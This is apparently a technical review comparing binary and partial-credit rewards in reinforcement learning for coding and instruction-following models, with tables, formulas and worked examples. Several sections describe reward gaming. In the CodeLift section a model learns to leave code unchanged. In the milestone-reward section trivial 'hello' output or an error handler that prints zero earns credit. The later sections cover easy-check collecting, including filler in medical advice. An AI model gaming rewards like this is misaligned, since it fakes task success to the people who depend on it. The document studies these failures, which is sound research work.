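At step 5, the average task reward was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Under GRPO, that small spread is enough to supply a signal, because an answer that scores 0.03 above the average of such a group gets an advantage of 1.

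One example suggests that the model's main difficulty with exact match was phrasing. The reference answer to a question about a music service was "Spotify", and a trained model replied with a 14-word sentence that named Spotify and added what the user listened to. A judge model gave this reply the top score of 5, but it scores 0 on exact match and about 0.13 on F1. A better binary check, such as whether the reply contains the right name, might also have supplied a signal.

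The graded reward also improved the results very little. After training on questions from two benchmarks, the average F1 rose from 0.119 to 0.131 on one and from 0.141 to 0.155 on the other, and the judge's average ratings did not improve. Partial credit gave GRPO a training signal, but these runs had at most 212 training questions.

*WEAVE* offers a comparison closer to ordinary software work. Starting from the same trained checkpoint, the team ran GRPO with groups of eight under each reward, with the same number of rollouts. The percentages of the 300 benchmark tasks that each model fully solved, worked out from the reported gains, were:

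| Reward | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Binary | at most 9.7 | at most 14.7 |
| Share of requested tests passed | 10.7 | 15.7 |
| Combined reward with Graph Credit | 12.7 | 18.3 |

The plain fractional reward beat the binary one on both models, as expected when a full pass requires several linked changes to all work. The lead could be as small as one percentage point, or three tasks. The combined reward did better still, but only that run also ordered its tasks from simple to complex dependencies, which Li and colleagues found added about one point. In a separate test, removing Graph Credit from the combined reward lowered the score by 1.7 points. Respecting dependencies therefore seems to help, though only by about five tasks out of 300.

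### Two large agents trained on partial credit

Two recent studies used partial credit to train much larger models on long tasks. Both report big gains, but neither shows how much of the gain came from partial credit.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux terminal, where it runs commands, edits files and reads the output, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Many of the training tasks were too hard for the model to finish, so a binary reward would have given 0 to nearly every attempt at them. Instead, the reward counts the assertions that an attempt satisfies and divides by 20:

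$$R = \frac{\text{assertions passed}}{20}$$

The divisor is the same for every task, so a full pass on the median task, which has four assertions, earns 0.2, while satisfying half the assertions of a 20-assertion task earns 0.5. Yang and colleagues wanted this difference because they had designed harder tasks to have more assertions and each assertion to represent a similar amount of work. If the verifier's report is missing, the reward falls back to 1 or 0 for the whole task.

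For attempts at a single task, this reward is the pass rate times a constant. GRPO's standardisation would cancel that constant, removing the extra weight for harder tasks. T1 instead uses PPO, which gets its baseline from a separate network, so the trainer also needs only one rollout per task and each step covers 512 different tasks.

The team also tried GRPO with the same reward. The GRPO-trained model solved 51.7% of the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 after both 10 and 20 steps, while the PPO-trained model solved 56.2% after 10. The team attributes GRPO's lower score to groups in which every attempt fails, which provide no gradient. That is a good explanation for a binary reward but a weaker one here, because failed attempts can earn different rewards by satisfying different numbers of assertions. Ties may still have been common, since a task with four assertions has only five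 possible scores. GRPO also uses several rollouts per task, which leaves room for fewer tasks in each step.

These are the main results, including results from an earlier run with a binary reward. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard count tasks solved, while the long-horizon benchmark gives partial credit.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
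| Base model | 43.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Base model, then binary reward | 47.2 | 20.3 | – |
| After supervised training | 49.4 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| Then partial credit, unfiltered tasks | 59.9 | 25.4 | – |
| Then partial credit, filtered tasks (T1) | 64.0 | 27.9 | 38.0 |

Comparing the 3.4-point gain under the binary reward with the 14.6-point gain for T1 does not isolate the effect of partial credit, because the binary run also started from the base model, used a different set of tasks, began with an untrained baseline network and lacked one of the techniques that stabilised the later run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ablation that changes only the reward. The difference is equally consistent with a large benefit from partial credit and a large benefit from better tasks and more stable training.

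The T1 run is also hard to interpret. The average reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then stayed nearly level, but the benchmark score stayed between 55% and 57% from step 20 to step 60, then rose to 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. The team suggests that the model was changing which assertions it satisfied without satisfying many more of them, which could produce more full passes at the same average reward. Chance probably contributed too, because the rise from 57% to 64% is about six tasks, repeated tests of one checkpoint vary by about three tasks, and 64.0% is the highest score of any checkpoint on the same benchmark.

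Most of the improvement came on tasks of medium difficulty, where the share solved rose from 58% after supervised training to 78%. On hard tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%, a small gain for a reward meant to help with tasks the model can't yet finish. One possible reason is that the trainer launches 560 attempts per step and keeps only the first 512 to finish. The slowest attempts, often at the hardest tasks, earn no credit.

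Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, tested the gated reward on an even larger model, the roughly trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code. They used the gate for 1,000 tasks that involved changing real software projects. Another 700 terminal tasks had no existing tests to break, so their reward was the plain fraction of criteria met. The model went through the tasks once, in groups of eight rollouts. They trained it with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way but clips the update for a whole attempt instead of token by token.

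The model improved on all six benchmarks the team tried:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
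| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The intervals are wide because some benchmarks are small and each model had one run per benchmark, apart from two published scores used as baselines. The gain on SWE-Marathon, for example, is four tasks. Together, though, the results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), even when Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision, Terminal-Bench 4, count as one benchmark. Four of the benchmarks came out after the company had collected its training tasks, so the model could not have been trained on copies of them.

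This study has no ablation against a binary reward either, and none against partial credit without the gate. Its case for partial credit rests on applying the earlier zero-variance formula to groups of eight. That calculation shows what a binary run might have lost, but the 1,700 expert-built tasks might have produced much of the improvement under either reward.

There is better evidence that the original model's failed attempts included partial success to reward. In the team's own test, the model failed 83 of the DeepSWE tasks. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour, and 84% of failed attempts broke no existing test, so the gate would have left most of their partial credit intact.

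One of these failures involved a web-software task with 20 listed requirements. The original model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. Correcting the mistake raises the fractional reward only from 0.88 to 1. But if seven rollouts in a group of eight make this mistake and one avoids it, GRPO gives the same advantages as it would under the binary reward. If all eight make it and some also fail other tests, the binary reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero, while the fractional reward still favors the rollouts that pass more tests.

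## Direct comparisons on tasks the model can sometimes solve

That extra signal is useful to the extent that it makes full passes more likely. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing runs that differed only in the reward. They trained on 3,521 programming problems, 2,641 from LeetCodeDataset and 880 from LiveCodeBench, and tested on 403 newer ones. Training ran for 768 steps, or about 14 passes through the training set, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They made only one update from each batch, so clipping never took effect, and they applied no penalty for drifting from the original model.

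The comparison used GRPO on three models and was repeated with RLOO on one of them. Two of the models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, does not.

| Model | Algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
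| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On pass@1, the binary and fractional rewards give results within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four pairs, and the binary reward leads by 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B. On pass@16, the binary reward leads in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

A difference of two percentage points on 403 problems is about eight problems. In the first pair, the binary run solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate run did not, and the pass-rate run solved 8 that the binary run did not. If each run were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 23 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The four pairs also share their test problems, and there is no measure of how much results vary between random seeds. The pass-rate reward may be slightly worse than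 the binary reward, but the results are much stronger evidence that it is not much better.

With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, the binary run left about 820 training problems unsolved, meaning that no sampled attempt passed every test. The pass-rate run solved only about 50 of these, even though partial credit should help most on them. Neither run solved the remaining 774, which make up 22% of the training set. The pass-rate run also failed on about 50 problems that the binary run had solved.

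### A head start that did not last

Under GRPO, the pass-rate run on the DeepSeek model was clearly ahead early in training, but the binary run then caught up. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that the lead comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which turns small differences in pass rate into full-sized advantages when full passes are rare. The early lead may still be useful to someone who can only do a short run.

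They also tried two variants on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. The first gave more weight to the harder tests within each problem, meaning those passed least often by programs from three models of different strength. This run reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, both slightly below the run that used the plain pass rate. The weights imitate MiMo's, but Xiaomi has not published all the details, so a different set of weights might do better.

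The second variant used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the other 512. It reached 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, almost exactly the scores of the run that used the binary reward throughout. Switching therefore avoided the pass rate's lower pass@16, but the head start had no lasting benefit. (A warm-up on partial credit has worked on puzzles that the model could not solve at all, where the binary reward had nothing to reinforce.)

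### A dense reward with a weak direction

Li and colleagues checked the scores from the DeepSeek model's training, leaving out the zero-variance groups. They found that 47.2% of the scores lay strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of the groups had at least three different scores. If a problem's tests had usually passed or failed together, nearly every score would have been 0 or 1, and the pass rate would have added little.

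They then examined the direction of the updates, using a probe that works as follows:

1. Take an early checkpoint from the run that used GRPO and the pass rate, and pick problems on which none of the 16 attempts is a full pass.
2. Sample solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and keep the problem if one of them passes every test. This left 392 problems, each with a correct reference solution $y_{\text{full}}$.
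3. Compute the GRPO advantages $A_i$ from the pass rates and take one small step of size $\eta$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

4. Measure how much the step changed the log-probability of the reference:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

The model never trains on the reference, which only serves to measure the direction of the update. For a small enough step, the change is approximately

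$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

Each dot product is large when making attempt $y_i$ more likely also makes the reference more likely, which tends to happen when the two programs have a lot in common. So $\Delta$ is positive if attempts with high pass rates have more in common with the reference than attempts with low pass rates.

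On most of the 392 problems, $\Delta$ was close to zero. For comparison, Li and colleagues added a correct solution to each group and gave it a reward of 1. $\Delta$ was then clearly positive, whether the other attempts kept their pass rates as rewards or got zeros. They made the added solution by rewriting the reference, so that the update would not train on the exact text used to measure $\Delta$.

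This comparison is demanding because rewarding a rewritten copy of the reference is almost certain to make the reference more likely. The binary reward gives these groups no update when nothing is added, so its $\Delta$ is zero. By this measure, the pass rate's updates did little good and little harm. The probe helps explain why the denser reward did not help, but not why the pass rate finished behind on pass@16.

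That deficit may come from the groups that do contain a full pass. In those groups, a pass-rate reward gives some of the credit to attempts that only nearly passed, as it did with the slow program in the first bookings example.

The probe's result is also hard to reconcile with the pass rate's early lead, since groups without a full pass are most common early in training. One possible reason is that the probe measures only how a single update affects the same problem. Learning to read the input correctly, for example, might barely change the probability of any one reference solution but still help on hundreds of problems. An update could also favour a correct program that looks quite different from the reference.

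### High scores for attempts on the wrong track

To see why the updates were so weak, Li and colleagues picked 20 of the problems at random and repeated the small step with one attempt at a time. In many groups, the steps on some attempts made the reference more likely and the steps on others made it less likely. These steps largely cancel when the trainer adds them together.

DeepSeek-R1 then compared every failed attempt with the reference and chose a reason for the failure. Attempts that followed the reference's approach and needed only a small fix counted as nearly right. Attempts that used a different core algorithm, relied on a rule of thumb that happened to fit the tests, or were too slow counted as taking the wrong approach.

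One problem gives a grid of integers and asks, for each cell, for the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One attempt computes the product of the whole grid as an enormous integer and divides it by each cell. It passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another attempt is closer to the reference solution but has a logical error and passes fewer tests. Using the pass rate as the reward gives the first attempt a higher score, even though the second needs less work to become correct.

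Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both attempts that were nearly right and attempts on the wrong track. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring attempt on the wrong track passed more tests than the best-scoring nearly right one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), the update reinforced at least one attempt on the wrong track and penalised at least one that was nearly right.

These figures depend on a model's judgement, so Li and colleagues repeated the labelling with different instructions and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge:

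| Judge | Wrong track has the best score | Wrong track reinforced, nearly right penalised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original instructions | 36.5% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, three other versions | 32.2–37.4% | 21.7–41.9% |
| GPT-5.4, all four versions | 28.8–37.4% | 21.5–26.6% |

The first measure hardly changes, so it seems fairly reliable that the pass rate ranks a wrong attempt first in about a third of the groups that contain both correct and wrong attempts. The second is much less stable, and 57.4% is the highest of the eight results. The original instructions also told the judge each attempt's pass rate, and leaving it out lowered DeepSeek-R1's figure from 57.4% to 41.9%.

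The second measure can be high even when the pass rate is a reasonably good guide, because a group counts if it contains at least one attempt of each kind with the wrong sign. Suppose a group has five attempts of each kind, and the pass rate gives each attempt the right sign 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the group counts is then $(1 - 0.8^5)^2$, or about 45%.

It is also unclear whether reinforcing an attempt that takes the wrong approach does any harm. Learning to write a slow but correct program may make it easier for the model to find the fast one. Li and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would be to train without the misranked attempts and see whether the model solves more problems. Their explanation is plausible and fits the probe, but it was made after the fact.

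### Other comparisons on programming problems

*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, reports a similar result with a larger model. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with each reward. With the pass rate as the reward, fewer groups had identical rewards, so the trainer discarded about a third as much data as with the binary reward, and training was faster. But the model finished 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. *Magistral* suggests that partial rewards can reinforce incorrect solutions and may be more sensitive to small differences between implementations.

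The pass-rate model's responses also lengthened more slowly. In a different experiment, the team found that the reward rose with the logarithm of response length, so shorter responses may explain some of the gap, and a longer run might have narrowed it. Both runs also took the same number of steps, but the binary run had to generate more attempts to fill each batch, so the gap might have been smaller if both had used the same amount of computing.

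*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the pass rate as the reward for its programming tasks, on the grounds that the model can still learn from programs that fail only on corner cases. Its eight-billion-parameter model improved from 58.5% to 61.6% on LiveCodeBench during reinforcement learning, but that training covered mathematics as well as code, so these scores do not show how much the choice of reward contributed. The loss also includes a term that trains the model to imitate the correct attempts in each group, which encourages full passes separately from the pass-rate reward.

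In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that using the plain pass rate as the reward worked less well than the binary reward. A recalibrated form of partial credit, which the next section describes, did better than both.

### When doing nothing earns a high score

All of these experiments used self-contained programming problems. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for agents that repair existing software. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,455 issues, using groups of eight rollouts and RLOO advantages. They planned 200 steps for each reward, but stopped any run whose validation score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 steps.

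The plain pass rate and a version with fixed weights for difficult tests both failed this comparison, and both runs ended at step 50. In an existing project, most tests check behaviour that already works, so a change that does nothing can score close to 1. When Xu and colleagues applied the pass rate to a set of attempted repairs, the average loss in score for breaking something was 3.71 times the average gain for making progress. Shortly before the pass-rate run ended, 58.3% of the total positive advantage was going to attempts that left the pass rate unchanged, so the model was learning to leave the code alone.

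A program written from scratch cannot earn most of its score this way. This may be why the pass rate only levelled off in the earlier experiments but collapsed here. Counting only the tests for the requested behaviour, as Mehta and colleagues did, removes this incentive.

Xu and colleagues propose a different remedy. They merge tests that pass and fail on exactly the same attempts, and treat each merged set $g$ as a single check. If $d_g$ is the share of distinct result patterns in the group that fail this check, its weight is

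$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

A check that every attempt passes gets a weight of zero, so an attempt no longer earns anything for tests that nobody broke.

One of their examples is a task in the data-analysis library pandas. Three of its nine tests check for the same deprecation warning in different classes, one checks a list of names, one checks that an older function still works, and four pass on every attempt. One attempt adds the warnings but gets the other two behaviours wrong, while another gets those two right but omits the warnings. The first attempt has the higher pass rate, 0.78 to 0.67, but the second scores higher with the merged and weighted checks, 0.63 to 0.38.

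The table shows single-attempt accuracy on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and on 266 Python issues from SWE-bench Pro. The harmonic mean in the third row combines the pass rates for requested and existing behaviour, and is low if either rate is low.

| Reward | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Binary | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Harmonic mean of the two pass rates | 34.5% | 16.9% |
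| Adapted from Wang and colleagues | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Merged checks, final result only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| Merged checks, with credit for intermediate versions | 38.3% | 20.2% |

The fifth row is the fairest comparison with the binary reward, because the last row also changes how credit is divided within an attempt. To divide the credit, the trainer also runs the tests on earlier versions of the code, about 2.35 per attempt. In the fifth row, which omits this step, merging the checks gains 1.2 points on Verified and 3.3 on Pro.

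The gain on Verified is too small to rely on, because the binary run's score varied between 30.4% and 35.0% across evaluations after step 180, and each reward had only one training run. The 3.3-point difference on Pro amounts to about nine issues. The merged checks gave a signal in about 75% of groups, compared with 48% for the binary reward, but this large increase in signal density produced only a modest gain in accuracy.

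### A checklist in place of tests

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards on tasks that no program can check. At Meta, they trained the Llama 4 Maverick model to follow complicated instructions, such as a request for five to eight hiking trails in a fixed format, ordered by duration. For each answer, a judge model that they had trained on assessments by human experts marked every criterion on a checklist as met or not met.

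One paper compared three rewards: the binary reward (which it calls all-or-nothing), the fractional reward, and the average of the two. The benchmark has 1,645 prompts in three categories. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion on its checklist. The checklists average between six and ten items, depending on the category.

| Reward | Single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Average |
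|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half and half | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 6.7 points above the untrained model in the reported averages, compared with 4.3 for the mixture and 2.2 for the fractional reward. The 4.5-point gap between the all-or-nothing and fractional rewards is about two and a half times the error expected from testing on this many prompts. That error excludes differences between training runs, and He et al. call the comparison preliminary.

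Some of the numbers also look wrong. The mixture's three category scores average 52.8, but the printed average is 55.7. Its first category score is also 55.7, so someone may have copied one figure into the wrong place. If the printed average is right, the first score should be 64.3. If the category scores are right, the mixture did worse than the fractional reward, and the reported ranking of the three no longer holds.

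The row for the fractional reward is also odd. Every other model in the paper scores higher on single requests than on instructions from earlier turns, but the model trained with this reward scores 14.6 points lower. The two scores may have been swapped. If so, the fractional reward improved performance on single requests instead of making it much worse, but the average would not change and the all-or-nothing reward would still lead.

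He and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The first is that the all-or-nothing reward trains the model to meet every criterion on the checklist, which is also what the benchmark measures. The second is that the judge sometimes gets a single criterion wrong, which adds noise to the fractional reward. The second explanation is weaker because these mistakes also affect the all-or-nothing reward. If the judge recognises a met criterion 95% of the time, a perfect answer to an eight-item checklist has only a 66% chance of earning the all-or-nothing reward, while its average fractional reward is still 0.95.

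### How far these results carry

The models in the programming comparisons had between 4 and 30 billion parameters. The two much larger agents in the previous section improved a lot with partial credit, but neither had a matching run with the binary reward. A larger model might write fewer programs that take the wrong approach, which would make its pass rate a better guide, but these experiments don't show whether that happens.

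Li and colleagues also kept the learning rate and other settings fixed instead of tuning them for each reward. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves open whether the pass rate would do better with settings tuned for it.

The programming comparisons all used methods that compare attempts within a group, without the learned value function that PPO uses to predict the reward. With a value function, a one-test difference would no longer count as much as a full pass just because the rest of the group had tied. The value function might also learn which parts of a program tend to earn credit. But it would still predict the pass rate, so the slow program that passes nine tests would still score higher than a nearly correct one that passes four.

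The final scores, too, count only full success. This is reasonable for software that has to work, but it means the models trained with the binary reward were trained on exactly what the benchmarks measure. Neither Li and colleagues nor He and colleagues report the average share of checks passed on the test tasks. Models trained with the fractional reward might well score higher on that measure, just as approach A in the bookings exercise has the better average pass rate without ever producing a full pass.

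## How partial credit leads a model to collect easy checks

A model can raise its average share of checks passed without getting closer to a full pass, because many test suites have many easy tests and only a few hard ones. Suppose the task is to write a function that evaluates arithmetic expressions such as 2 + 3 × 4. Eighteen of its 20 tests have no brackets, and the other two have nested brackets.

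One program ignores brackets. It multiplies and divides first, then adds and subtracts from left to right, so it passes the 18 easy tests and scores 0.90. Another program is a parser that handles brackets at any depth, but it groups subtractions from the right, so it computes 10 − 3 − 2 as 10 − (3 − 2) and returns 9 instead of 5. Four of the easy tests contain a chain of subtractions like this one. The parser passes the other 14 easy tests and both hard ones, and scores 0.80.

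The parser needs only a small correction, while the other program needs a different design. But the pass rate counts every test equally, so passing the two hard tests adds 0.10 and failing the four easy ones subtracts 0.20.

Suppose a group of four contains three programs that ignore brackets and one parser that handles them, with rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 and the parser −1.73, so the update most strongly discourages the only attempt that solved the difficult part. A group with a single success under the binary reward would have the same advantages with the signs reversed. Here, the binary reward would give all four programs 0, so the model would learn nothing from the group, but it would not be trained to avoid parsers.

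Whether parsers become rarer over the whole of training depends on how often they are already correct. If a safe approach always scores $c$, and a riskier one scores 1 with probability $s$ and $f$ otherwise, the riskier one has the higher average only when

$$s > \frac{c - f}{1 - f}$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $f = 0.8$, the parser has to be right more than half the time. (The same formula gives the 83% threshold for approaches A and B in the bookings exercise.)

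Adding easy tests raises the threshold. Suppose the author adds 80 more expressions without brackets, with the same share of subtraction chains. The program that ignores brackets now scores 0.98 and the faulty parser about 0.78, so attempts at the full parser have to succeed about 91% of the time to match the simpler program's score on average. The software repairs in the previous section are an extreme case.

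### How many tests are already easy

Wang and colleagues (January 2026, since revised) measured how heavily real test suites lean toward easy tests. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs that Qwen3-8B wrote before training passed it. In a collection called TACO, 53% of the problems had suites in which over 90% of the tests were easy. The figures for two other collections were 57% and 58%. Tests of medium difficulty also became easier during training, which skewed the suites further.

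These figures probably overstate the problem, because they include tasks that the model already solves most of the time. If 85% of the programs for a task pass every test, all its tests count as easy, so the model has no hard ones to neglect.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through the group's average reward. Let $w_k$ be the weight of test $k$ and $\rho_k$ the share of the group's programs that pass it. The average reward, which serves as the baseline, is

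$$\bar r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\rho_k$$

Easy tests dominate this sum because there are many of them and their pass rates are close to 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attempt beats the baseline mainly by passing more easy tests than average, and that progress on hard tests contributes little. They call this cardinality bias.

A high baseline does no harm by itself, though, because easy tests raise each attempt's own score as well. Subtracting the baseline from the reward of attempt $y_i$ gives

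$$R_i - \bar r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\big(s_k(y_i) - \rho_k\big)$$

A test that every attempt passes adds zero to this sum, whatever its weight, so an easy test affects the update only when some attempts fail it.

In an example from the paper's appendix, a task has 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 95% and a weight of 0.15, and one hard test with a pass rate of 20% and a weight of 0.67. One attempt passes the hard test and 90 easy ones. The hard test adds 0.67 × 0.8, or +0.54, to its advantage, and the easy tests add 0.15 × (90 − 95), or −0.75, so the total is −0.21. The total is negative because the attempt failed five more easy tests than the average attempt did. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the size of the baseline instead, but the advantage would have been +0.54 if the attempt had matched the average on the easy tests.

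Partial credit biases a model toward easy tests only when either the approach that passes the hard tests tends to fail easy ones, or one mistake breaks many easy tests at once, as the subtraction mistake does.

### Making easy tests count for less

The remedy, VeRPO, recalculates the weight of each test for every group:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_k}}{\hat N(\rho_k) + \delta} \qquad\qquad \hat N(\rho_k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-(\rho_k - \rho_j)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

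The numerator falls as more attempts pass the test. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the experiments, the numerator is 1 for a test that no attempt passes and about 0.14 for one that every attempt passes. $\hat N$ is a smoothed count of the tests with about the same pass rate, so 18 equally easy tests together get roughly the weight of one. The width $\sigma$ controls how similar two pass rates must be to count together, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by very small numbers.

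If each easy test in the arithmetic exercise has a pass rate of 90% and each hard test 10%, an easy test has a weight of about 0.009 and a hard test about 0.41.

| Program | Plain pass rate | With VeRPO's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores brackets | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Parser with the subtraction mistake | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correct parser | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The two faulty programs now rank in the opposite order, but correcting the subtraction mistake earns only 0.04. Training on these weights alone would do little to move a model from partly correct programs to fully correct ones, so VeRPO adds a binary reward for passing every test. In some experiments, the model could submit up to four programs per problem and see the test results between submissions. The binary reward therefore shrinks with each submission, from 0.95 for a full pass on the first to about 0.81 on the fourth.

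The smoothed count treats tests as similar if their pass rates are similar, whatever they test. A test of nested brackets and a test of division by zero share a weight if equally few attempts pass them. The merged checks described in the previous section avoid this by combining only tests that pass and fail on exactly the same attempts.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, with ten rollouts per problem. These are the percentages of problems solved when the model could submit up to four programs:

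| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| VeRPO's binary reward alone | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Plain pass rate alone | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Weighted by difficulty alone | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Plain pass rate plus binary | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Weighted by difficulty, plus binary | 30.6 | 35.1 |
| Full VeRPO | 33.1 | 40.4 |

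The paper's headline gain of 8.83 points is the difference between the first and last rows on Codeforces. VeRPO's binary reward reaches 34.7 without partial credit, so partial credit accounts for about 5.8 of those points. The other 3.1 may come from the smaller reward for later submissions, or from chance. Adding the plain pass rate to the binary reward gains only about one point, so most of the benefit of partial credit depends on the weights.

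Both kinds of weight seem to be necessary. Once the binary reward is included, weighting by difficulty alone does slightly worse than no weighting. Wang and colleagues also write that difficulty weights on their own do worse than the binary reward. This is true on LiveCodeBench, but on Codeforces the difficulty weights do 3.6 points better.

The gain is much smaller elsewhere. Averaged over six benchmarks, VeRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 3.1 points when the model could submit several programs and by 1.3 points when it could submit only one. The single-program setting is the closest to the comparisons in the previous section. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the gain was 2.9 points on Codeforces and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench. Since the large gain appears on a different benchmark for each model, and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs, I would trust the averages more than the gain of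 8.83.

The experiments support the paper's fix better than its claim that partial credit leads a model to collect easy checks. Direct evidence for that claim would be that the model trained on the plain pass rate passed more easy tests and fewer hard ones than the model trained on binary rewards, but the paper reports only how often solutions passed every test.

### Rewards for getting part of the way

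Trainers can also create easy checks themselves. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, start from the observation that many failed programs are close to working. In their tests of existing models on competition problems, about 60% of the failures printed the wrong output and about 25% printed nothing at all. Some of the silent programs had computed an answer but never printed it. Even the pass rate gives such a program 0, the same as one with a syntax error, so they defined a reward with milestones:

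| Furthest point reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $K$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/K$ |

A program that prints "hello" for every input gets a reward of 0.6, although it does nothing towards the task. Suppose a serious attempt has a 30% chance of passing every test and otherwise crashes, which gets 0.2. Its average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is lower than the reward for printing "hello". The serious attempt would need a success probability above 50% to have the higher average reward.

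This depends on how the serious attempt fails. If it prints a wrong answer instead of crashing, it still earns 0.6, so the model loses no reward by trying. The model could also wrap its program in an error handler that prints a zero when the program fails, which would raise the serious attempt's average reward to 0.72. The milestones are therefore most dangerous early in training, when complicated programs crash often and the model has not yet learned to make them print something when they fail. Once every attempt prints something, they all earn the 0.6, and it no longer affects the advantages.

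The total reward was 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a tool that looks for risky patterns in Python code. The program that prints "hello" contains no such patterns, so it would get the full security score and a total reward of 0.76 out of 1.

Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on example solutions and then with PPO, and tested each version on 20 problems. Before PPO, 45% of its programs had valid syntax. That share fell to 15% and 25% in two PPO runs and rose to 60% in a third, which continued from the first. Only the version from the third run passed any tests, and it did so on just one of the 20 problems.

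The paper describes this experiment as a pilot, and it cannot show whether the milestones helped. The rise from 45% to 60% is a difference of three programs, and no run used a binary reward for comparison. Producing valid syntax while passing almost no tests could be a first step towards working programs, or the model could be learning only to earn the milestone rewards.

The reported average rewards also don't fit the scale. Every program got the full security score, which contributes 0.40, and valid syntax on 45% of programs should add at least 0.05. The average before PPO should therefore be at least 0.45, but the reported figure is 0.40. Perhaps that figure uses the plain share of tests passed, which was zero for that version, instead of the scale.

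### Longer answers that help less

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides clearer evidence of a model collecting easy checks. It studied medical advice, using a weighted sum of the checklist criteria met as the reward. A correct decision to send someone to hospital can earn as much as a reminder to drink water, even though the model often gets the clinical reasoning for that decision wrong and can add the reminder with almost no difficulty.

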